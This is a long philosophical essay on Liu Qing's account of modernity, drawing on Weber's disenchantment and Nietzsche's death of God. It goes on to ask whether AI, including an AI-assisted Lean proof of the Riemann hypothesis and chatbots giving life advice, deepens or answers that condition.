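# Liu Qing on modernity, disenchantment and artificial intelligence

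## Liu Qing's account of the modern condition, up to 2021

Liu Qing (刘擎, born 1963) is a Chinese political philosopher who teaches in Shanghai and explains modern Western thought to a wide public. His central subject is modernity, the way of life that grew up with industry, cities, markets and natural science and left people without a shared religious or moral authority. His CV on East China Normal University's website lists two degrees in chemical engineering (1982 and 1985), followed by a master's from Marquette University and a doctorate in political science from the University of Minnesota. He finished the doctorate in 2003, joined East China Normal University the same year, and has been Zijiang Distinguished Professor there since 2019. His books include *The Undetermined Moment* (2006), on modernity and Western thought, and *The Myth of Chineseness* (2013). He also helped translate *A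 Secular Age*, by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, into Chinese. The Harvard-Yenching Institute's *Liu Qing* lists two more books from 2021, *Great Reversal*, on Western intellectual trends since 2000, and *Lectures on Modern Western Thought* (《西方现代思想讲义》).

In 2021 New Star Press published Liu's *Lectures* (catalogued as *Liu Qing xi fang xian dai si xiang jiang yi*), an introduction to modern Western thought for Chinese readers. In February 2020 Liu had begun a course on twentieth-century Western thought for the general audience of Dedao, a Chinese platform comparable to TED Talks. The opening lecture was about being an awakened "modern person". He explained his choice of thinkers that April in a magazine interview, which the historian David Ownby translated as *Liu Qing Interview with Southern People Weekly*. He left out the classical texts and chose people whose ideas had visibly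 shaped public culture, even among those who have never heard their names. By then he had given the German sociologist Max Weber the most prominent place in his university courses for about ten years, because he regards Weber as representing the maturity of modern thought.

Asked in that interview what concerned him most, Liu traced the problem of modernity to Nietzsche's announcement that God is dead and Weber's that the world is disenchanted. After them, he said, people had lost the universal standards that once stood above human life, or at least could no longer treat them as self-evident. That qualification commits Liu to much less than Nietzsche or Weber claimed. It still leaves the questions of what a person should rely on to orient a life and what norms a society should rest on.

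### Weber's streetcar

Weber set out the idea of disenchantment (祛魅) in "Science as a Vocation", a lecture to students in Munich in November 1917. Many of them belonged to activist youth groups and wanted a political message. He declined, telling them that a scholar who plays the prophet betrays the office (Hunter 2018, *Science as a Vocation, Philosophy as a Religion*). People remember the lecture for its picture of modern life and, as Plough magazine rightly says, hardly ever for its ostensible subject, academic careers.

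In loose usage, disenchantment means society's gradual loss of belief in magic and spirits, as the essayist Sean Trott describes it in *The scientific vocation in a disenchanted world*. Weber meant something more exact, which he explained using a streetcar. A passenger who is not a physicist has no idea how the car gets into motion and does not need to know. He counts on the car's behaviour and plans his day around it. Weber said that a hunter in a tribal society knows incomparably more about his own tools. He made the same point about money, betting that if he asked the economists in the hall why it buys sometimes more and sometimes less, almost every one of them would give a different answer.

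The growth of science does not mean that each person understands more of the conditions he lives under, and he may well understand less. The change is in what people believe. The passenger believes that he could find out how the car works if he wished, that no mysterious forces are moving it, and that people "can in principle control everything by means of calculation", in the translation that Setiya (2023) quotes in *The Politics of Disenchantment*. He relies on technical means where the hunter pleads with spirits. Disenchantment is therefore compatible with almost complete personal ignorance, provided that somebody knows, or could know, and that the passenger trusts them.

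Liu accepts this description and thinks the change cannot be undone. As long as the mobility that came with industry, commerce and urban life is irreversible, he told his interviewer, people have no choice but to face modernity's difficulties. But the modern person he describes is less calm than Weber's passenger. According to a viewer's notes on his television interview, *十三邀-刘擎*, Liu said that more and more factors govern a person's fate, that some of them are distant and quite beyond understanding, and that everyone feels some loss of control. This remark about how life feels is compatible with Weber's claim, which was about what people believe to be possible in principle.

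### Means, ends and the iron cage

Weber distinguished two kinds of rational action. Instrumental rationality is reasoning about the most effective means to a given end, as when a company compares two routes by time and cost. Value rationality is acting on a conviction that something is right or worthwhile in itself, whatever the result, as when a person keeps a promise out of honour even though it will ruin them. The two often work together, since a person can choose a goal out of conviction and then calculate how to reach it. Weber feared that modern institutions would rely on calculation alone, and that no one would ask what it was for.

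In *Liberalism in Contemporary China*, an essay on the prospects of liberal thought in his country, Liu uses the Spring Festival to show what calculation misses. More than two hundred million people travel within about forty days, queuing overnight for tickets and putting up with packed stations. Liu writes that the custom looks irrational through "disenchanted eyes", because a cost-benefit analysis would favour visiting family in a quieter month and finding food and entertainment closer to home for less. He argues that the homecoming has an ethical significance that calculation cannot capture, because in it people express respect and gratitude and renew their kinship. In Weber's terms, the travellers are acting on value rationality mixed with a good deal of tradition, which Weber classed separately. Liu also notes that the stations would not be crowded if these migrants had not left home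 to earn money.

The image of the iron cage comes from the end of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). Weber argued that Puritans worked with methodical discipline because they understood work as a calling from God and took success as a sign of salvation. Their discipline helped to build the modern economic order, which then no longer depended on their faith. Weber wrote that the Puritan wanted to work in a calling, whereas we are forced to. He said that care for worldly goods should have lain on the believer's shoulders like a light cloak but had hardened into a casing of steel, which his American translator, Talcott Parsons, rendered as the "iron cage". The philosopher Julian Young describes the combined result of rationalization and disenchantment as a loss of freedom and meaning.

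Liu is mainly concerned with the loss of meaning. He lists estrangement and the cyclical crises of capitalism among modern ills, but he puts far more weight on what people have gained. In the same essay, he says the Chinese state first moved city dwellers into the *danwei*, the socialist work unit, and organised villagers into communes. Market reform then loosened both. People began to think of themselves as taxpayers, shareholders and property owners with a claim to privacy, and stopped calling each other "comrade". Someone who has lived through these changes will probably not see the market as the most restrictive system, and in Liu's account modern people suffer less from confinement than from having to decide.

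### What science leaves open

In his Munich lecture, Weber used examples to argue that science cannot make the decision. Medicine can keep a dying patient alive, but it cannot determine whether or when that life is worth living. A scientist can say which means serve a chosen end, what side effects to expect, and which ultimate position a practical stance commits someone to, but can go no further. The Sermon on the Mount teaches people not to resist evil, while a worldly ethic of dignity teaches them to resist it or share the blame, and no experiment can decide between the two. Weber called this a struggle of gods, in which the old gods have climbed out of their graves as impersonal forces and each person must choose which to serve. This conflict of ultimate values, more than the disappearance of spirits, makes the disenchanted world hard to live in.

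Kieran Setiya, a moral philosopher at MIT, thinks the argument rests on two confusions. First, Weber treats draining the world of spirits as if it also drained the world of value. Second, he confuses two senses of "science". The natural and social sciences cannot tell us how to live, but the German *Wissenschaft* covers systematic knowledge of every kind, and Weber would need a separate argument to show that this excludes ethics. Setiya borrows an example from the essayist E. B. White, who found a 1950 newspaper forecast of "rainy and dismal" weather. We do not need divination to see that a day is dismal. People disagree about values, but scientists disagree too, and nobody concludes that there is no scientific knowledge.

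This seems right, and it weakens any argument from disenchantment to the conclusion that there are no moral truths. It weakens Liu's account much less because, with that qualification, he needs to claim only that no standard is self-evident to everyone any longer. In the essay on liberalism, he distinguishes the fact of pluralism from value pluralism. A Chinese person today is not surprised to meet a Buddhist, a Maoist, a Christian and a vegetarian, and can admit that they all exist without concluding that their values are equally valid.

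Liu also thinks that equal respect for persons, whatever ideals they live by, can be defended as the basis of political order. He deliberately limits his argument to China, where society has become egalitarian, individualist and plural, and holds that no other principle can order such a society without coercion. He concedes that this may not convince his opponents, since the appeal to peaceful coexistence already ranks peace above other goods, and a person who puts orthodoxy first will reject that ranking. Weber's struggle of gods then recurs in the choice of a principle for political order.

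### Religion that did not go away

The most serious historical objection to this account is that the world was never disenchanted. In *The Myth of Disenchantment*, Josephson-Storm argues that the familiar story, in which modern people stop believing in spirits, myths and magic, is wrong as broad cultural history. He argues that attempts to suppress magic failed more often than they succeeded, and that even the human sciences were more enchanted than scholars suppose. This casts doubt on disenchantment if it is a claim about how many people hold such beliefs.

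The usual reply is that Weber was describing the public standing of such beliefs. A person may consult a fortune-teller and still expect an engineer to calculate the load on a bridge. Liu reads Weber in a similar way, as saying that the noblest values have withdrawn from public life into mysticism and close personal relations, where people still care about them. He also draws on Taylor, who holds that religion is no longer a worldview everyone shares but still guides how many people live. Taylor says that modern believers and unbelievers alike feel "cross pressures" from the alternatives around them.

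Liu then makes the reply harder to defend, because he does not think sacred values stay private. In imperial China the political order was sacred. He argues that after the 1911 revolution this sacredness moved into the reformer Kang Youwei's vision of a world of great harmony, then into the Communist "new man", and lately into talk of national rejuvenation. Liberals, who treat the state as a provider of public goods, have little to offer people who want to belong to something worth a sacrifice. Liu compares this unmet longing to a ghost that has lost its body and is looking for another, and he fears it may find one in extreme nationalism or fascism. He reads Weber's conflict of the gods as predicting this kind of return. That stretches the passage somewhat, since Weber's main point there was that the gods cannot be reconciled.

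If Liu is right about the state, sacred values have only partly left public life, and he is describing a form of re-enchantment, the return of sacred authority to a world thought to have lost it. Disenchantment then has to mean only that any sacred claim now competes with others and none is assured of general assent. This thesis is weaker than the one Weber's readers usually take from him, but it is much easier to defend against Josephson-Storm, because surviving magic and revived religion only add to the number of competing claims. Liu has also worked on these questions with colleagues. The Si-mian Institute at his university lists a symposium that he chaired and introduced, with papers on post-secular society and on how the West came to be "enchanted" in the first place.

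### The death of God

Nietzsche foresaw the ghosts in *The Gay Science* (1882), where he wrote that God is dead but that people may still show his shadow in caves for thousands of years. In section 125, which gives the fuller statement, a madman lights a lantern in the bright morning, runs into the marketplace and cries that he is looking for God. The bystanders, most of whom do not believe in God, laugh and ask whether God has got lost or emigrated. The madman answers that all of us have killed him. He asks how we managed to drink up the sea, wipe away the horizon and unchain the earth from its sun, and whether there is still any up or down. Then he sees their blank faces, throws his lantern to the ground and says that he has come too early, because news of the deed has not yet reached the people who did it.

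The audience's unbelief matters because these people have dropped Christian doctrine but kept its morality, and they suppose that the morality can stand without the doctrine. Nietzsche thought it could not. He used "the death of God" to mean the loss of the shared belief that had grounded European morality and purpose. Nihilism is the condition that follows if the highest values lose their authority and nothing replaces them. On his account, those values undermined themselves, because Christianity taught people to prize truthfulness, and truthful people eventually examined Christianity and could no longer believe it. Zou Shipeng, 邹 (2016), in *虚无主义的现代性病理机制*, identifies these values as a union of Plato's theory of Ideas with Christian teaching about a world beyond this one. In a note that Pasterczyk (2020) quotes in *The Idea of New Middle Ages*, Nietzsche announced the coming of nihilism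 as "the history of the next two centuries", which would put the present in the second half of that period.

Nietzsche's remedy was that people must create values. The madman hints at this when he asks whether we must not become gods ourselves to be worthy of what we have done. Nietzsche distinguished passive nihilism, which is weary and settles for comfort, from active nihilism, which clears the ground for something new. In *酒神精神對虛無主義的克服*, Liu Senlin (劉, 2022), a different scholar from Liu Qing, examines Dionysus as Nietzsche's symbol of creative intoxication and of a love that has overcome fear. He argues that this spirit can overcome passive nihilism but is plainly inadequate against the kind Dostoevsky portrayed, in which people break through the most basic moral limits. The difficulty is real, because a new value can be original and still be monstrous. 邹 holds that passive nihilism follows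 necessarily from modernity's break with tradition, and if so, no creative individual will cure it from within.

In 1988, Liu Qing heard lectures on both Nietzsche and Weber at a summer workshop for young university teachers in Beijing. He takes up Nietzsche's question but shows little interest in his remedy. In the essay on liberalism, he agrees with Taylor that the relation between modern secularism and religion is much more complicated than "God is dead" suggests. When he talks about the human will, he worries that people already trust it too much.

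### A self with too many answers

In *现代性自我如何可能*, Wang Xiaozhang (王 2015) compares Weber with his fellow sociologist Georg Simmel and finds that both faced pressure from an objective world outside and emptiness within after the death of religion. In Wang's account, Simmel looked for guiding values in the creative movement of life itself, while Weber hoped to revive something of the Puritan vocation, so that people would find themselves through devotion to a task. Neither thinker specifies which life or which task. That gap is the crisis of meaning, the difficulty of saying what a life is for once no shared authority settles the question.

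In the interview that Ownby translated, Liu describes the same predicament through three changes in what people take for granted. Modern people believe that nobody is by nature higher or lower than anyone else. They think each individual should have a space in which to make his own decisions and take responsibility for them. They also accept that others may live by different ideals. Liu observes that arranged marriages are not necessarily worse than freely chosen ones, but modern people reject them because they believe the choice belongs to the two who marry. None of these changes brings greater certainty, since neither equality nor the right to choose settles what a person should want. Liu says the trouble is that there are "too many solutions", and a person has to pick one and give reasons for it.

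Liu sees a weakness in the modern idea of autonomy. For Kant, a person is autonomous when he examines his wishes and acts on those that reason can endorse. In ordinary life, people take autonomy to mean getting what they want. It is awkward to tell an equal to think harder about his desires, and even if he does, there are no clear standards for judging them. Liu's example is marrying for love, an idea that took hold in Europe and North America about two hundred years ago. Some people warned at the time that love was too fickle a foundation for marriage. Liu argues that the institution survived because many unromantic traditions kept couples together. Those traditions are now weakening, and many young people fall in love but do not care to marry. Modernity as a whole may likewise depend on restraints that its own values gradually weaken. He sees a parallel in democracies that base everything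 on the will of voters but have no settled way to ask whether voters have thought it through.

Liu offers this as a possibility, and he is right to be cautious, because housing costs and women's earnings might explain much of the decline in marriage without modern values tending to undermine themselves. The argument does show where he disagrees with Nietzsche, because if the unexamined will is the problem, calling on people to create values more boldly will not solve it.

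Liu recommends a modest alternative. Plato's prisoner leaves the cave and sees the sun. Liu suspects that people who leave one cave mostly walk into another, but that they still learn something, because they realize they had been living in a cave only when they see others. When he was young, Chinese parents beat their children as a matter of course. Then people saw a culture where parents did not do this and order had not collapsed, and they could look at their own habits afresh. On this view, a person judges his wishes by exposing them to other ways of living and to honest argument, with no guarantee of where he will end up.

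Liu contrasts himself here with an older generation of Chinese scholars, who believed that patient searching would eventually lead out of the dark. He expects many competing solutions and some progress, but no final answer. He told an interviewer in 2020 that sudden catastrophes and technological revolutions are among the things that can overturn a settled answer.

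## What Liu Qing has said about technology and AI

A limited search found no statement by Liu on ChatGPT or on AI in general. He may well have made one, since the search did not cover his recent yearly surveys of Western thought. Whether he regards AI as a tool or as something new, what he thinks it lacks, and what he hopes or fears from it therefore remain open questions. Other Chinese scholars have drawn on Weber to discuss AI. In *AI 时代的数智治理*, for example, Chen Yun (陈云, 2025) uses value rationality and instrumental rationality to discuss how to govern it. Nothing links that argument to Liu, whose known remarks concern science, calculation and the feeling of losing control.

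Liu has written a survey of Western scholarship at the end of every year since 2003. In the magazine profile that Ownby translated, Zhou Lian praises Liu for choosing the year's most representative and forward-looking topics. If Liu chose AI as a topic, that would suggest he thought it important, but a summary of a Western author's view of AI would not show that he shared it.

Liu came to philosophy from engineering, and the profile gives no sign that he left because he distrusted technology. He first heard the term "information theory" in 1975, when a young man from the Science and Technology Commission travelled a long way to consult a translator who lived near Liu's family in Qinghai. Three years later he began a degree in polymer chemistry, enthusiastic about the "four modernizations", the state programme to modernise agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology. He says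 he moved to the humanities out of curiosity and a thirst for knowledge. In a 1987 article, written when he was also writing plays, he and three collaborators said that "theater makes people into people" and defended experimental theatre by comparing it to a scientific laboratory, arguing that each helps its own field to develop. At that stage, at least, he saw science as a model for the arts.

His comments on calculation came later and are more critical. In November 2005 the online edition of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* published his essay *「學術」與「思想」的分裂* ("The Split between 'Scholarship' and 'Thought'"), on Chinese intellectual life since 1992. Liu writes that teaching, research, publication, grants and prizes had increasingly come under standardised rules that let institutions assess them by calculation. Academic output rose sharply, he writes, but so did the number of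 poor studies, and imitation and plagiarism occurred from time to time. He also credits the change with producing young scholars who valued professional standards, and books and papers that followed scholarly conventions more closely.

To explain this, Liu borrows the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's distinction between intellectual work for other specialists, who judge it by the rules of their field, and work that serves demands from politics, the market or popular taste. Liu is concerned with how far intellectual life can keep its own standards under such pressure. This is close to Weber's worry about institutions that calculate without regard to purpose, although Liu is writing about rules for assessing academics and not about machines. He does not treat measurement as simply harmful, and any account of his attitude to technology should allow for that.

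By 2020 he was speaking about technology more broadly. Taken together, his remarks that year about industrialisation and technological revolutions present technology as part of the history that produced the modern condition, and as something that may unsettle it further. This general view of social change leaves open whether a particular invention will make people's lives better or worse.

On *Thirteen Invitations* (《十三邀》), a Chinese interview programme, Liu said that some of the distant forces that shape a person's fate govern that person without consent. Of his remarks, this comes closest to current worries about AI. The viewer's notes on the episode are undated, but they include a question about why young people want to "lie flat", or opt out of competition. That phrase became popular in China in 2021, so the interview probably took place then or later, though it may still predate ChatGPT.

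The passenger on Weber's streetcar relies on other people's knowledge, but he has at least chosen to board. An expert's knowledge does nothing for someone who never agreed to the arrangement. Liu's complaint is therefore partly political, because it concerns who has a say over the forces people live under as well as who understands them. In the notes Liu names no technology, and his words would apply as well to a financial crisis or a foreign government's decision as to algorithms.

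The rest of the interview suggests that he had economic and social changes at least as much in mind. Liu said that people of his generation had a better chance of succeeding if they worked hard, whereas such success is now rare. He compared the earlier period to a holiday and said that young people are suffering from its end and find it hard to accept that the less generous conditions are the normal ones. He attributed lying flat to many unmet expectations, which make young people doubt the story they grew up with and wonder whether they can leave the game. Liu added that shared pictures of society have weakened and been replaced many times in history.

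He also said that good judgement requires a person to remember that his own standards are not completely accurate, without doubting himself so much that he can no longer judge. Elsewhere in the interview, Liu took up the common complaint that someone can know many truths and still live badly. He answered that those truths become the person's own only through experience of life, and that being clever early is no substitute for it. Liu was talking about growing older, and the notes contain no comparison with machines, though a reader could turn his point into an argument about what a machine trained on text must lack.

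## Does AI deepen the modern condition or answer it?

Liu's view of AI is unknown, so any conclusion about AI drawn from his account of modernity is an inference. AI bears directly on three parts of that account: the faith in calculation, the lack of a shared authority over values, and the task of working out for oneself what to live for.

### Calculation without explanation

Weber's passenger did not need to know how the streetcar worked because an engineer did. People had designed it part by part, so they could explain it before they built it. Developers instead make a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and then adjusting them further until its answers are useful. This extends calculation to writing, advice and judgement, which people used to contrast with it. The developers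 can print every number and repeat every multiplication, but they mostly cannot explain in usable terms why those numbers produce one answer rather than another. Researchers can trace some of a model's internal steps, but no one can yet explain a whole model the way an engineer can explain a motor.

Some people who build complex software respond to it with something like awe. The sociologist Stef Aupers describes them in The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*. In 2001 he spent four months in Silicon Valley and interviewed about forty people working in advanced computing. Programmers told him software felt alive, and a designer in Sunnyvale predicted that artificial intelligences would be "our spirits", too complex to understand, with whom people would have to bargain. Aupers cites the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who thought magic grows out of people's powerlessness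 before a natural world they can't understand or control. In Aupers's view, opaque technology now has the same effect.

However, the interviews are weak evidence against Weber. In 2001 a patient programmer could usually find the line of code that caused a surprise, so the sense of a ghost in the machine arose even when an ordinary explanation was available. Aupers himself grants that the evidence for AI animism is "overly anecdotal".

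A better test came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a precise prediction about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof without an ordinary paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had accepted it.

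The check took only a day because the software only has to confirm that each step follows from the one before, without understanding the argument, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Alpöge said that he was still absorbing the mathematics. A written version would be about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

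Weber's formula joins mastery by calculation with understanding, but here the first arrived without the second. Anyone with enough computing power could confirm the result, yet mathematicians could not say why the theorem was true. Later events suggest that the explanation is only delayed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. By then Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide is far from finished, since it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott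 Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

A proof is easier to explain than the system that found it, because each line follows from earlier ones by a rule, so the person explaining it has definite steps to condense. The numbers inside a model may never reduce to an account that a person could grasp.

Even so, this kind of ignorance does not refute disenchantment, because a system made entirely of arithmetic gives nobody a reason to believe in mysterious forces. It does weaken the confidence in mastery that went with disenchantment. Weber's streetcar passenger trusted somebody who understood the streetcar, while a person who relies on a language model trusts its record of good results, and sometimes another machine's explanation of them. Liu's remark about distant factors quite beyond understanding was not about AI, but it fits this person better than it fits Weber's passenger.

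### Enchanted machines and enchanted users

Aupers calls AI an object of "magical re-enchantment" because of how people treat it. Wei Yidong (魏屹东, 2025), a philosopher at Shanxi University, uses the same vocabulary in *人工智能发展如何抉择* to describe a property of the machine. Wei calls AI "disenchanted" if it has no mind and "re-enchanted" if it is conscious. Wei holds that all present systems are, strictly speaking, disenchanted, however surprising their behaviour. Wei places "simulated-enchantment" AI (拟魅), which acts as though it had a mind, between the two, and recommends building this kind because it is technically feasible and ethically acceptable. Wei sees no need for conscious machines, which could cause people much more trouble.

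Wei is not discussing Weber, who uses the word "disenchantment" differently. Weber's disenchantment concerns what people believe about the world, so a mindless machine could re-enchant the world in his sense if enough people took it for a spirit. This makes Wei's middle course riskier than it looks, because people are most likely to see a mind in a machine that imitates one well. Wei concedes that philosophers cannot yet say how to tell such an imitation from a real mind.

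In *Technological Religions*, published in VoegelinView, the sociologist Paul O'Connor suggests why people might make this mistake with computers in particular. He observes that spears and trains extended the powers of the body, and that nobody sought spiritual communion with a steam engine. Computers extend memory and reasoning, which people have long associated with the soul and with God. O'Connor's clearest example is Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2017 to worship a godhead based on AI. It closed in 2021 and reopened in 2023, when Levandowski claimed that several thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI through the church, a small number compared with the followers of established religions.

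Chen describes a more ordinary danger that is more likely to spread, in which people defer to algorithms and AI without believing in spirits. Chen writes that technology disenchants the world and then becomes a phantom itself. Algorithms already steer what people buy, eat and pursue, and AI is becoming an "electronic parent" to adults.

Liu compares sacred longing to a ghost in search of a body. AI would be an odd body for it, because a private conversation with a chatbot offers neither a community nor a cause, though it does offer relief from having to decide.

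### Asking a machine how to live

Liu says the modern trouble is "too many solutions", so a machine that recommends one seems helpful, and in part it is. A language model can do much of what Weber thought science could do for someone facing a choice, cheaply and at any hour. Someone who cannot decide whether to forgive a brother who cheated him or take him to court could ask it to set out the case from the Sermon on the Mount and then from an ethic of dignity. A model could also help people follow Liu's recommendation to test their wishes against other ways of living, since its training text comes from more ways of life than any one person will encounter.

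Picking one of the positions raises a different problem. Wei describes a language model as searching existing language for the statistically dominant answer. This is too simple as a general description, because no existing text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But it still points to a real difficulty with advice about life, since the most common opinion may be wrong.

Developers add their own judgements. The philosopher Yuk Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, points out that learning machines need people to tell them which results are correct, and that low-paid workers in developing countries do much of this work. "Correct" has a plain meaning when the task is to recognise a face, but anyone who marks advice about a marriage as good, or writes the instructions for marking it, has to make a value judgement.

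The people who build AI disagree about ultimate ends. Chen contrasts two camps. Effective accelerationists want AI to advance at full speed and could accept it replacing humanity as a step in evolution. Supporters of "superalignment" want developers to align AI with human values before it becomes too powerful, even if this slows them down. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned with the support of Microsoft and 95 per cent of the staff. Chen interprets this crisis as a fight between the two camps, in which the board stood for value rationality and Altman for instrumental rationality.

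The labels do not fit well. On Chen's own description, accelerationists put evolution above everything, which makes it as much an ultimate value as human survival. The quarrel between the camps therefore looks more like Weber's struggle of gods than a dispute in which only one side has values. This also counts against Chen's hope that a "cognitive revolution" will reconcile the two rationalities, as electric cars are supposed to have reconciled growth with care for the environment. Better engineering can reconcile goals that people already share, but it cannot settle whether humanity should give way to something cleverer.

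Setiya's criticism of Weber offers the strongest case that AI could answer the modern condition. If ethics is a field of knowledge, a system that can solve problems mathematicians could not solve for 167 years might also find moral truths. A person who distrusts Claude can still accept its mathematical proof, because programs that other people wrote have checked it. But ethics has no such checker, and people with different convictions would reject different premises of a moral argument. They would have to weigh the machine's reasons for themselves, as they would a friend's. Even a true answer from a machine would therefore join the existing answers without being self-evident to everyone, which is all that Liu's account requires.

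A chatbot can, however, make a choice of values hard to see. Someone who asks a priest for advice knows roughly where the priest stands. The same person may take a chatbot's advice as neutral, although a company he has never dealt with has shaped what it recommends. If the chatbot's influence is large enough, Liu's complaint about forces that govern people without their consent would apply here. The user may also hide his own choice by rephrasing a question until the chatbot gives the answer he wanted, which fits Liu's worry that people take autonomy to mean getting what they want.

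Chen ends the article with a draft manifesto calling for AI to stay silent in moments of art, solitude and mourning, and to leave the interpretation of the world to human intuition. The proposal is attractive, but bereaved people are often the ones who most want an answer, and a developer who programmed AI to stay silent would be imposing a view of how to mourn.

### Reason and rank

Western philosophers have often defined human beings by *logos*, the Greek word for both speech and reason. Hui wrote in 2023 that AI seemed to have conquered this domain too, and that panic was growing with the loss. At the time, he still thought that machines reflected in a purely formal way, which was not enough to deal with content. The Riemann proof makes that limit hard to defend. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty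 years. The Riemann hypothesis was also the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions drawn up in 2000, that AI solved in the space of about three months.

Observers drew opposite lessons from the result. The commentator Alberto Romero wrote in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that mathematicians were watching "a field die". The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage welcomed the result in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) and repeated what he tells students, that the goal is to understand, not to be first. He agreed with a colleague, Jacob Tsimerman, that anyone who proves theorems for personal glory is now in the wrong place or time, but that those who want to understand have much to look forward to.

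Stressing that a human expert guided Claude for months is a weak defense of the old self-image. OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt, as Torres notes from a report in Quanta Magazine. Understanding is a safer basis for that self-image, because nobody can understand something for someone else. A student who has not followed a proof does not understand it just because a professor or a machine has followed it. Liu makes a similar point in the remark about truths and experience of life.

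The loss AI brings is different in kind from the death of God. AI takes away only humanity's rank as the best reasoner on earth, which never gave anyone a purpose in life. Losing that rank doesn't damage the equality Liu describes either, because that equality never depended on how well a person reasons.

The loss does more harm to Weber's remedy, which is devotion to a task. If a machine can finish the task first, people devoted to it have to ask whether they cared about the result or the work itself. Persiflage has an answer, but it will console a number theorist more easily than a translator who needs the income.

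Nietzsche's remedy was to create values, but Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026) think that machines have begun to take over even this. In *社会生产的自动化及其后果*, they argue that automation has spread from producing goods to producing meaning, now that AI writes essays and makes art. They follow the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who held that information increases while meaning declines. They argue that the result is "transparent nihilism", in which people go on exchanging words and images that no longer come from anyone's life, and society keeps only its outward form. This version fills the empty place left by Nietzsche's nihilism with things that nobody meant, which is closer to Liu's complaint about too many solutions.

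Many of Hu and Wang's examples predate generative AI. Mobile phones relieve the longing for distant relatives and also end the habit of worrying about them. Online conferences attract famous speakers, and then it hardly matters whether anyone says something new. These examples show convenience weakening relationships, but not that meaning as a whole is disappearing. A value in Nietzsche's sense also needs someone who lives by it. A model can describe many ways of life without having to live any of them, so people still have to create values themselves.

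They may prefer not to. Hui recalls the philosopher Hannah Arendt's suspicion that freedom from labour would lead only to consumerism. That would be close to what Nietzsche called passive nihilism, and on this point AI seems more likely to deepen the modern condition than relieve it.

### Whether there is only one modernity

Hui objects to treating modern technology as a single thing with a single history, as all these arguments do. He cites the philosopher Karl Löwith, who argued that the idea of history moving towards a final goal came from Hebrew and Christian belief. Hui finds the same idea in both those who expect AI to save humanity and those who expect it to end the world. He asks people to treat machines as prostheses that extend what their users can do, instead of imagining them as rival humans. He also calls for "technodiversity", a variety of technologies that fit different human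 realities.

Hu and Wang make a related demand, drawing on Marx. They want people to conceive a modernity unlike the West's before the damage is irreversible, and they think this requires changing the mode of production as well as going beyond AI ethics. Chen argues that AI cannot understand the Confucian virtue of *ren* (仁), or benevolence, because it has no body and feels no pain.

This objection is strongest against the worry about human rank. If one tradition defined humanity by *logos*, a machine that reasons is a shock mainly to that tradition. Someone who thinks *ren* makes people human loses much less when a machine proves theorems.

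This argument is weaker against Liu because, although he takes his vocabulary from Weber and Nietzsche, he bases his case on social changes he sees in China. A distinctively Chinese technology would not reverse those changes. Its designers would have to choose which Chinese values to build in, and Buddhist, Maoist and Christian neighbors in Shanghai would probably give them different advice.
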